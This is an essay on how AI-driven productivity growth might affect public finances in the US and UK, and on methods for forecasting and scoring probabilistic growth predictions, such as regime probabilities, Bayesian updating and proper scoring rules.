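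The boom would have to be enormous. CBO expects spending of 24.4 percent of GDP in 2036. If spending stayed the same in dollars and revenue kept its 17.8 percent share, a deficit of 2 percent would require output to be 23 percent above CBO's projection:

24.4 ÷ (17.8 + 2) ≈ 1.23

That means about 2 percentage points of extra growth every year for ten years, roughly twenty times CBO's allowance for AI. A somewhat smaller boom might be enough if revenue rose faster than GDP, as it did in the 1990s, when a soaring stock market brought in more capital gains tax, though those fiscal gains disappeared within a decade. AI could also make health programmes cheaper to run.

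Harris and colleagues then considered five ways in which an AI boom could differ from earlier ones, and found that together these could cancel more than half of the saving. The deficit would then still be above 4 percent of GDP. Bove reports several of the estimates behind this:

- **Longer lives.** Better medical care could mean 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, all entitled to pensions and health care.
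- **Fewer workers.** In the disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people work, so they pay less tax and more of them need benefits.
- **Income moving from wages to profits.** The government taxes wages more heavily than most income from capital, so it can collect a smaller share of a larger economy.
- **Higher interest rates.** These add around $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
- **An arms race.** Competition with other countries over military AI adds more than $350 billion to defence spending over ten years.

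Interest and defence together account for roughly $100 billion a year, less than a tenth of the amount cancelled. Most of the loss must therefore come from longer lives, fewer workers and the shift towards capital income. Congress could reduce the loss from that shift by taxing profits more, but the model assumes it doesn't.

The interest estimate may be too low. With debt about as large as the economy, a rise of just over 0.1 percentage points in the government's average interest rate would add $60 billion to its interest bill. A rise of a full point would cost more than $450 billion in 2036, and a boom this large could easily push rates up that much as companies borrowed to invest. An economist writing in the Washington Examiner has a model in which faster productivity growth increases the deficit, because interest and health care spending together rise by more than tax revenue. Health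 spending rises in the model because richer people want more care and the health sector becomes little more efficient. If AI made hospitals much more productive, that part of the argument would fail.

The Budget Lab at Yale also found that job losses could cancel about half the gain to the budget. It used the survey by Karger and colleagues, and its main scenario has productivity growing by 2.5 percent a year, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). Gaudette and Moller report that this growth would reduce the deficit by 1.6 percent of GDP by 2035, or by 0.8 percent if fewer people worked and the government spent more on those who lost their jobs. Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, told Fortune (2026) that AI was unlikely to be an unlimited source of free money.

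### Savings the Treasury has already spent

Governments also rely on productivity gains when they plan public services. If a hospital can treat more patients with the same staff, ministers can promise shorter waiting lists without a larger budget. These gains help the budget by making services cheaper rather than by raising tax revenue, because hospitals and schools mostly don't sell what they produce.

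British departments have promised efficiency gains of almost £14 billion a year by 2028–29, including about £9 billion from the National Health Service (NHS). According to *Departmental Efficiency Plans* (2025), the NHS will reinvest its share in patient care, so the government has already committed the money. The plan requires NHS productivity to grow by 2 percent a year, compared with 0.6 percent before the pandemic.

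The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) estimated in October 2025 that the plans as a whole require public services to become 1.0 percent more productive each year, compared with an average of 0.2 percent a year in 1997–2019. If departments achieved only half of the planned improvement, the government would have to either find another £9 billion in 2028–29 or accept worse services than it had promised. If they achieved none of it, the extra funding needed would be £18 billion.

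The government later added to the target in the November 2025 budget. It cut planned growth in day-to-day spending for 2028–29 and 2029–30 from about 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, and said that further efficiencies would make up the difference. City AM's *‘Fiscal fiction’: IFS challenges Reeves’ tax measures* reports that this saved about £4 billion in 2029–30, a third of the headroom added in that budget. The details are due in a 2027 spending review. Nick Ridpath of the IFS told Civil Service World's *Budget 2025* that governments tend to promise future cuts and then not make them. In *Spending plans for public services are reliant on ever-more-ambitious productivity assumptions*, published by the IFS in October 2026, Harvey-Rich argues that ministers should concentrate on delivering the savings they have already planned before seeking more.

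Only a small part of these savings clearly depends on AI. The departmental plans name digital technology and AI as a common source of savings but give no total for AI. The Ministry of Justice expects digital reform, including AI, to save £121 million, which is less than 1 percent of the national total. The Ministry of Defence expects £11 million. The housing ministry plans to use AI for routine tasks such as note-taking, saving 500,000 hours of staff time a year, or the work of roughly 300 full-time staff. In the NHS, much of the improvement is supposed to come from surgical hubs, shared patient records and less use of agency staff.

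The first results are similar. HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports £9.2 billion of efficiencies, of which £366 million, or 4 percent, came from technology and digital transformation. AI's share could be larger, because another quarter of the total, mostly from the NHS, has no breakdown. It could also be much smaller, because the 4 percent includes things like cancelled software licences. Departments supplied the figures, and the National Audit Office has not audited them. The Institute for Government, in *The government should back up its impressive savings and efficiencies figures*, calls for the chancellor to publish as much detail as the previous government did.

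The plans could therefore still work if AI delivered less than expected, but they may come to depend on it more. The government now expects every department to become at least 1 percent more efficient every year, indefinitely. On today's budgets, that means finding another £3.5 billion in savings each year, after departments have made the easier ones.

If AI brought smaller gains than expected, tax revenue and public services could fall short together. A £7 billion loss of revenue and a £9 billion top-up for services would use up the whole £15 billion of headroom.

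### When optimism costs more than pessimism

CBO describes its estimates as roughly symmetrical, so growth 0.1 percentage points faster than expected improves the budget by about as much as growth 0.1 percentage points slower harms it. But what a government can do once it discovers the error depends on whether the forecast was too high or too low.

Suppose a government expects AI to bring in an extra £2 billion in tax revenue next year, £4 billion the year after, then £6 billion and £8 billion, and it increases spending to match. If AI adds nothing and the government realises this after three years, it has borrowed an extra £12 billion and has to close an £8 billion gap at once by raising taxes or cutting services people have come to rely on. A government that expected nothing from AI would be £12 billion better off than planned over the same three years if the money did arrive, and could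 take its time deciding how to use it.

Forecasters' slowness adds to the cost, because every year of delay makes the eventual correction larger.

An overly pessimistic forecast can also do harm that can't always be reversed. A government that cuts spending because of one can restore the budget when growth improves, but some patients will already have waited longer for treatment. IPPR warned in 2025 that cutting the productivity forecast by 0.5 percentage points would force about £44 billion of tax rises or spending cuts, slightly more than George Osborne's emergency budget of 2010. It argued that such a squeeze would itself slow growth. The data were also uncertain, since statisticians typically revised a year's productivity growth by around 0.6 percentage points, up or down, within three years.

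That is a good argument against making the forecast itself cautious. If the OBR deliberately forecast too little growth, governments would raise taxes or cut spending more than they needed to in most years. They can protect themselves by keeping the central forecast and leaving more headroom, which at least lets voters see what the caution costs and judge whether it is worth it. An extra £10 billion of headroom requires £10 billion of higher taxes or lower spending.

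A government can also wait to commit money until growth arrives, or pass measures that adjust automatically. For example, it could schedule a tax cut to begin only once revenue has passed a set level. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) consider combinations of faster growth, job losses and a shift of income towards capital, and emphasize policies that work well across different outcomes. Income support for people who lose their jobs does this, because it costs little if AI displaces few workers.

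## How should the growth effects of transformative AI be forecast?

Transformative AI is AI able to do most economically valuable work. Forecasters should publish probabilities for several possible growth paths, rather than a single figure, because a small chance of a very large effect barely changes a central forecast. To do this, they can start from past technologies, spread probability over different kinds of growth, agree in advance which signals would change those probabilities, score the results, and keep a public record of every forecast.

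### Start from past technologies

Reference-class forecasting predicts a new case from the outcomes of similar past cases, rather than from the details of the new one. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013), Bent Flyvbjerg, who studied the transport forecasts described earlier, traces the idea to the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Kahneman liked to illustrate it with a school curriculum he had helped to write. His team guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months, but it took eight years. After the team made its guess, a colleague recalled that about 40 percent of similar teams had never finished and the rest had taken at least seven years.

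The natural reference class for AI is general-purpose technologies, which spread through most industries, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey report in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that, under a narrow definition, there have been only two or three since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, more questionably, information and communications technology. Economists who use a looser definition find a handful in every historical period.

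The estimate depends heavily on how many past cases are counted. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, something that has happened in none of n past cases has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening in the next. None of the three narrow cases raised growth by anything like 8 percentage points (pp) a year, so the rule gives AI a 20 percent chance of doing so. An earlier book by Bekar and the same two colleagues lists 24 general-purpose technologies since the start of farming, and using that count lowers the chance to about 4 percent.

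A forecaster can get a few more cases by looking at changes in growth, whatever caused them. The OBR divides British history since 1761 into nine eras of productivity growth. The last column is calculated from the OBR's rounded figures.

| Era | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) | Change from the previous era (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| 1761–1800 | −0.1 | – |
| 1801–1830 | 0.5 | +0.6 |
| 1831–1859 | 1.2 | +0.7 |
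| 1860–1884 | 1.8 | +0.6 |
| 1885–1913 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| 1919–1939 | 1.3 | +0.4 |
| 1946–1973 | 3.8 | +2.5 |
| 1975–2007 | 2.3 | −1.5 |
| 2009–2025 | 0.4 | −1.9 |

Growth sped up five times. Four of those increases were between 0.4 and 0.7 percentage points, and the other followed a world war. Dividing history into eras probably exaggerates the changes, because historians draw the boundaries where growth shifted. The new official method of counting hours would also make the latest fall in growth smaller.

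The table also shows that growth follows technology only loosely. Electricity began to spread in the late nineteenth century, just as British growth slowed. The gains from steam came only after 1830, because the first industries to use it were a small part of the economy, according to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). Computing produced gains faster than steam or electricity had, and the same article therefore predicts that AI will too. Bekar and colleagues argue that a general-purpose technology can keep growth going without causing a visible surge.

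The list is also biased by hindsight, because it contains only technologies that succeeded. Bekar and colleagues point out that hydrogen fuel cells had many of the right characteristics but never became efficient enough to spread. In 1950 nobody could have been sure that the computer would do any better. A fair reference class would include every technology that looked this promising at a similar stage. AI has already had some of the success that fuel cells lacked, since Carollo and colleagues judge that it is spreading widely, improving quickly and prompting related inventions.

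Forecasters should set aside some probability for an unprecedented outcome and use history for the rest. Critics can fairly say that history is the wrong guide to a technology defined by its difference from everything before it. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which supports forecasting from past cases, concedes that the method may miss extreme outcomes that lie outside all precedent. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) says that planners who think their project is safer than the reference class need objective evidence for it, or they bring back the optimism that the method is meant to remove. Forecasters who think AI will raise growth more than every earlier technology should also have objective evidence for that view.

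### Spread probability over different kinds of growth

AI's effect on growth could vary in how long it lasts as well as in size. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from those that raise growth for much longer. An earlier version (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) gives the light bulb as an example of the first kind. It permanently raised output per hour, but growth returned to its old rate.

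Transformative AI might affect growth differently. In the model in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), growth probably speeds up once the last weak link that needs human thinking disappears, and the supply of physical capital then limits growth instead.

The possible growth paths are very far apart. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) examines paths in which AI adds 0.12 or 0.68 percentage points to annual growth, and one in which growth climbs steadily from about 2 percent to 18 percent a year by 2045. A bell curve centred between them would put most of its probability on outcomes that fit none of these paths. It is better to give each kind of growth, or regime, its own probability, as the table does for the 2030s with invented numbers.

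| Regime | Extra growth (pp a year) | Probability | Contribution to the mean (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added growth | 0 | 25% | 0 |
| Modest | 0.4 | 45% | 0.18 |
| Strong | 1.5 | 25% | 0.375 |
| Transformative | 8 | 5% | 0.40 |
| All regimes | | 100% | about 0.96 |

The median is 0.4 pp, because there is a 25 percent chance of a smaller effect and a 30 percent chance of a larger one. The mean is about 0.96 pp, more than twice the median. The transformative regime has a 5 percent chance but accounts for over 40 percent of the mean. A budget office that published only the median would leave out most of the expected effect, even if it estimated every probability correctly.

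Compounding widens the gap. If growth without AI is 1.8 percent a year, output rises over ten years from 100 to 124 in the modest regime, and to a probability-weighted average of 133 across all four regimes.

One objection is that nobody knows the probabilities, and that the mean depends heavily on the least certain one, the chance of transformative growth. If that chance is 1 percent instead of 5, and the chance of no added growth is 4 points higher, the mean falls to 0.64 pp. If it is 10 percent, and the chance of no added growth is 5 points lower, the mean rises to 1.36 pp. The median stays at 0.4 pp in both cases.

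That is a good reason to publish the mean for several sets of probabilities, rather than only the median, which hides the disagreement. Readers can dispute a stated 5 percent chance of transformative growth, but they can't tell from a median of 0.4 percentage points whether the forecaster considered the possibility.

Governments still shouldn't budget on the mean, because in this example growth would fall short of it 70 percent of the time, and overspending is usually harder to reverse than underspending. They can keep basing the budget on the median and show the full set of probabilities next to it.

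### Decide in advance what would change the forecast

Forecasters took about five years to recognise the computing boom because they waited for productivity data. They could react sooner to AI by also watching what it can do, how much people use it and how much companies invest in it. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast several of these measures for 2030 under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The table gives the median forecasts for the United States.

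| Measure | Latest figure in the survey | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 3.4% | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% |
| Share of electricity used by AI | 1% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Workers' share of output | 55.5% | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Annual growth in labour productivity | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 3.2% |

Hours of use and electricity best distinguish rapid progress from slow progress, since both are about three times as high when progress is rapid. Workers' share of output differs by only three percentage points, a gap that a recession or a boom in profits could easily obscure.

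A forecaster can turn such a measure into an update with Bayes' rule:

new probability = old probability × chance of the signal in that regime ÷ overall chance of the signal

Take as the signal that AI assists at least 20 percent of work hours by 2030. The forecaster first writes down how likely that would be in each regime. The chances in the second column below are invented, but they follow the survey in treating such heavy use as unlikely unless AI progresses quickly. The overall chance of the signal is:

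0.25 × 0.05 + 0.45 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.25

| Regime | Chance of the signal | Old probability | New probability if it appears | New probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added growth | 5% | 25% | 5% | 32% |
| Modest | 15% | 45% | 27% | 51% |
| Strong | 50% | 25% | 50% | 17% |
| Transformative | 90% | 5% | 18% | 0.7% |

If the signal appears, the median rises from 0.4 to 1.5 pp and the mean from 0.96 to 2.3 pp. If it doesn't, the median stays at 0.4 pp and the mean falls to about 0.5 pp. Official forecasters could publish both results now, so that everyone would know before the data arrive what the forecasters will conclude in each case.

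This only works if the signal helps predict growth, and it may not. The survey's three cases describe what AI can do, and the economists expected fairly modest growth even with rapid progress. Carollo and colleagues also find it difficult to translate measured capabilities into real-world productivity. A forecaster in 1987 who revised forecasts based on the number of computers in offices would have expected a boom about eight years too early.

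Forecasters can track signals more closely tied to output. One is how much staff time firms save after subtracting the hours spent checking AI's work. Another is the share of tasks that people do. In Jones and Tonetti's model of automation, with their preferred settings, growth eventually explodes if that share falls by more than about 1.75 percent a year. Nobody measures the share well today, but a statistics agency could regularly ask firms about it.

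Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. A wave of enthusiasm could raise both AI use and data-centre investment. If a forecaster who had already counted AI use treated investment as an independent and equally informative signal, the probability of transformative growth would rise from 18 to about 36 percent. If investment had risen only because of the same enthusiasm, the probability should stay at 18 percent.

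### Score the whole forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) calls a rule "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they really believe. Two proper rules suit growth forecasts, and lower scores are better in both.

The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

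score = −ln(probability of the outcome)

A forecaster who gave the outcome a 45 percent chance scores 0.80, and one who gave it a 1 percent chance scores 4.61. A forecaster who called it impossible receives an infinite penalty. For a quantity such as growth, which can take any value, the rule uses the height of the probability curve at the outcome.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also gives credit for being close. It starts with the average distance between the forecast values and the outcome, then subtracts half the average distance between two values drawn at random from the forecast. For the regime probabilities above and an outcome of 0.4 pp:

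(0.25 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0 + 0.25 × 1.1 + 0.05 × 7.6) − ½ × 1.23 ≈ 0.14

For a single-figure forecast, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the size of the error, so evaluators can use it to compare a budget office's central figure with a full set of probabilities.

The next table compares two forecasts. The wide forecast uses the original probabilities of 25, 45, 25 and 5 percent for the four regimes. The narrow one puts much more weight on modest growth, with probabilities of 10, 85, 4 and 1 percent.

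| Extra growth that occurs | Log score, narrow | Log score, wide | CRPS, narrow | CRPS, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pp | 2.30 | 1.39 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 pp | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 1.5 pp | 3.22 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| 8 pp | 4.61 | 3.00 | 7.37 | 6.43 |

If the wide forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, that forecaster will do better on average under both the log score and the CRPS. But the narrow forecaster will still get the better log score 45 percent of the time and the better CRPS 70 percent of the time, so one decade of growth is a poor test of which forecaster understood AI better.

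The CRPS and the logarithmic score can also disagree, as they do when AI adds nothing. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) criticises the CRPS for giving good scores to outcomes near the middle of a forecast, even when the forecaster considered them unlikely. This is a problem for forecasts that combine separate growth regimes. Suppose a forecaster expects growth of either 0–1 percent or 7–8 percent, with equal chances. If growth turns out to be 4 percent, which the forecast ruled out, the CRPS is 1.67 (lower is better). If growth is 0.5 percent, which the forecaster thought quite possible, the score is worse, at 1.79. The paper recommends always reporting the logarithmic score, and for AI forecasts it makes sense to publish both.

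Official forecasters also need to match the figure they publish to the error measure used to judge it. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains that publishing the mean minimises the expected squared error, while publishing the median minimises the expected absolute error. In the regime example, the best figure to publish is 0.96 pp if forecasts are judged by squared error and 0.4 pp if they are judged by absolute error. The OBR aims for the median, so evaluators should judge its forecasts by absolute error.

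Scoring forecasts works worst for the rare events that matter most. After an AI boom, people might well credit a forecaster who predicts a boom every year. *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (2021) describes this problem and offers a partial remedy: score every forecast, but give more weight to a range of outcomes chosen in advance. *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (2024) finds that even weighted scores have trouble assessing forecasts of extremes, and proposes checking separately whether extreme events happen as often as forecasters say they will. A single country has too few growth booms for that check. Budget offices could get more cases by forecasting productivity for individual industries, where large jumps are common, although an industry can boom without the whole economy doing so.

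### Keep every forecast and publish the misses

A forecast is hard to score if its publisher has replaced it with a newer one. Official forecasters should therefore archive every version with its probabilities, the data available at the time and a precise definition of the outcome. Britain's revised count of hours worked, described earlier, shows why the definition matters.

The OBR comes closer to this than most forecasters. The law requires it to assess its past forecasts at least once a year, and in June 2026 it reviewed the three scenarios it had published in July 2020, early in the pandemic. Output returned to its pre-pandemic peak by the start of 2021 in the upside scenario, by the end of 2022 in the central scenario and by late 2024 in the downside scenario.

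The scenarios were fairly accurate on output. According to the OBR, real GDP mostly ran between the central and upside scenarios and ended the five years broadly in line with the central one. Government borrowing also stayed between those two scenarios in the first two years, when forecasters knew very little about how the pandemic would develop.

All three scenarios, however, used the same inflation path, because the OBR expected the pandemic to reduce demand and supply together. Prices rose by 23.8 percent over the five years, compared with a forecast of 7.7 percent. Inflation picked up in 2021 as demand recovered faster than supply, before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which the OBR could hardly have foreseen.

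The headline figure for borrowing hid much of this error, because higher receipts offset most of the extra spending. In 2024–25 the government borrowed £152 billion, £36 billion more than the £116 billion in the OBR's central scenario. Spending was £216 billion higher than expected and receipts were £180 billion higher, largely because inflation raised both.

AI scenarios could likewise share a mistaken assumption. Three scenarios with slow, medium and fast productivity growth would all be wrong about the budget if each assumed that workers' share of income would stay the same and it then fell sharply. Forecasters should vary even the assumptions they feel sure of, and evaluators should check the parts of a forecast as well as the total.

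Public scoring could push official forecasts towards the consensus, because an economist who is wrong alone attracts more criticism than one who is wrong along with everyone else. Scoring the full set of probabilities reduces this pressure, because a forecaster can get credit for giving an unpopular outcome a 10 percent chance without making it the central forecast. It also helps to choose in advance which forecasts will be scored. The OBR had a good reason to review its July 2020 scenarios instead of its official March forecast, and it published the March figures as well, but a less open forecaster could use the same freedom to pick whichever forecast had done best.

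### What surveys, markets and fan charts can add

**Expert surveys** are the easiest way to get probabilities for something that has never happened, but the way researchers combine the answers can remove the extremes. If nine experts see no chance of transformative growth and the tenth sees a 50 percent chance, the median is zero and the average is 5 percent. Karger and colleagues report both median and pooled results. With rapid AI progress, the economists' optimistic growth forecast for the late 2040s is 7.0 percent a year using medians, as given earlier, but 8.4 percent when the researchers pool all the probabilities. They use medians for their main results because medians may be more accurate, and pooled figures to show disagreement.

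The answers may also be unreliable. The researchers couldn't fit the answers of between 11 and 21 percent of the economists, depending on the question, into a consistent set of probabilities. They paid participants by the hour and gave prizes for the best written reasoning, because they couldn't reward accuracy about 2050 for another 24 years. The superforecasters in the survey had proved their skill on political questions over several years, which doesn't show that they can predict growth decades ahead.

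**Prediction markets** let people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so the price is a rough estimate of its probability. Traders lose money if they are wrong, and prices respond to news within minutes. But markets are bad at pricing unlikely events far in the future. If a contract on explosive growth within ten years costs 10 cents and a trader knows the true chance is 5 percent, betting against it means locking up 90 cents for ten years for an average gain of 5 cents, or about 0.5 percent a year. A government bond usually pays more, so the contract can stay overpriced. Traders who expect a boom also have less to gain from winning, for the same reason as MacAskill's side in the bet described earlier.

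If investors were confident of very fast growth, they would expect to be richer later and have less reason to save now, so governments would have to pay higher interest rates on their bonds. The OBR reports that in early 2026 British government bonds maturing between 2040 and 2065 paid roughly 2 percent a year above inflation. Investors evidently weren't counting on explosive growth, but if they gave it a 5 percent chance, that would be hard to detect in bond prices, which also reflect government debt, inflation risk and demand from pension funds.

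**Fan charts** show a central forecast surrounded by bands of increasingly unlikely outcomes. They make ordinary uncertainty easy to see, and evaluators can count how often outcomes fall inside each band. But the bands can leave out how likely a rare event is, which readers need to know. CBO gives a two-thirds chance that US GDP, before adjusting for inflation, will grow by an average of 2.7 to 5.1 percent a year from the end of 2024 to the end of 2036. That range is consistent with either a 5 percent chance of explosive growth or none.

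Filling in the missing probabilities with a bell curve will probably make the forecast worse. CBO's typical error over five years has been 1.1 percentage points. A bell curve of that width implies a chance of less than one in a trillion that growth exceeds the forecast by 8 points, and no one knows enough about AI to be that confident. A fan chart built from separate regimes would have a thin extra band far above the others, which would look odd but represent the uncertainty more honestly.

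**Scenarios without probabilities** work well as stress tests. A treasury can ask whether its pension system would survive a fall in workers' share of income without first agreeing how likely that is. The OBR's long-term productivity scenarios test the public finances this way. But readers have to guess the probabilities, and many will assume that the middle scenario is the most likely or that all are equally likely. Evaluators also can't score the scenarios. The OBR's July 2020 scenarios contained the path that GDP took, but a wider set would have too, and the OBR never said how confident it was in the range.

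These methods work better together. A survey can supply starting probabilities for the regimes, a fan chart can display them, and scenarios can show what each regime would mean for the budget. Markets are most useful for questions that will be settled within a year or two, because traders get their money back soon.

### Testing forecasts that take decades to come true

None of this can show directly that long-range forecasts of AI and growth are well calibrated. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, and each decade provides only one. Even fifty years without transformative growth would do little to distinguish a 5 percent chance per decade from a 1 percent chance. The probability of seeing no such growth in that time is 77 percent in the first case and 95 percent in the second, so that outcome is only about 1.2 times as likely under the lower figure. By then the technology would also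 have changed so much that the original probability no longer applied.

Looking at many countries adds less evidence than it seems to, because they would all be using much the same AI. A boom that reached thirty countries would count as one event rather than thirty.

Forecasters can instead build a record on questions that resolve within a year or two and bear on the longer forecast:

- What share of work hours will AI assist next year, in the same survey with the same wording?
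- How much time will an AI tool save in a workplace trial that has started but not yet reported, after counting the time spent checking its work?
- How much will firms that adopted AI this year raise their output per hour over the next two years, compared with similar firms that didn't?
- How much of the electricity supply will data centres use next year?
- By how much will statisticians revise their first estimate of this year's productivity growth?

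Twenty questions a year would produce 100 results in five years. If the questions were independent and a forecaster was 70 percent confident in each answer, about 70 answers should be right, and chance would rarely take the number below 61 or above 79. A forecaster who got only 50 right would clearly be overconfident. In practice the questions overlap, so evaluators would need more of them.

They can also test the method on the past. A forecaster could start with the data available in 1995, assign probabilities to several growth regimes, choose signals, and update the probabilities each year through the computing boom and the slowdown that followed. That would show whether the method detects a turning point sooner than official forecasters did, though anyone running the test today knows what happened and could choose signals that fit.

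A good short-term record is only indirect evidence that a forecaster's long-term predictions are reliable. Someone can predict AI use accurately every year and still be wrong about what happens when machines no longer need people for essential tasks, because that has never happened. A bad record is more informative, because if a forecaster repeatedly misjudges how much time AI will save in offices over the next year, there is little reason to trust their estimate of what AI will add to GDP by 2040.
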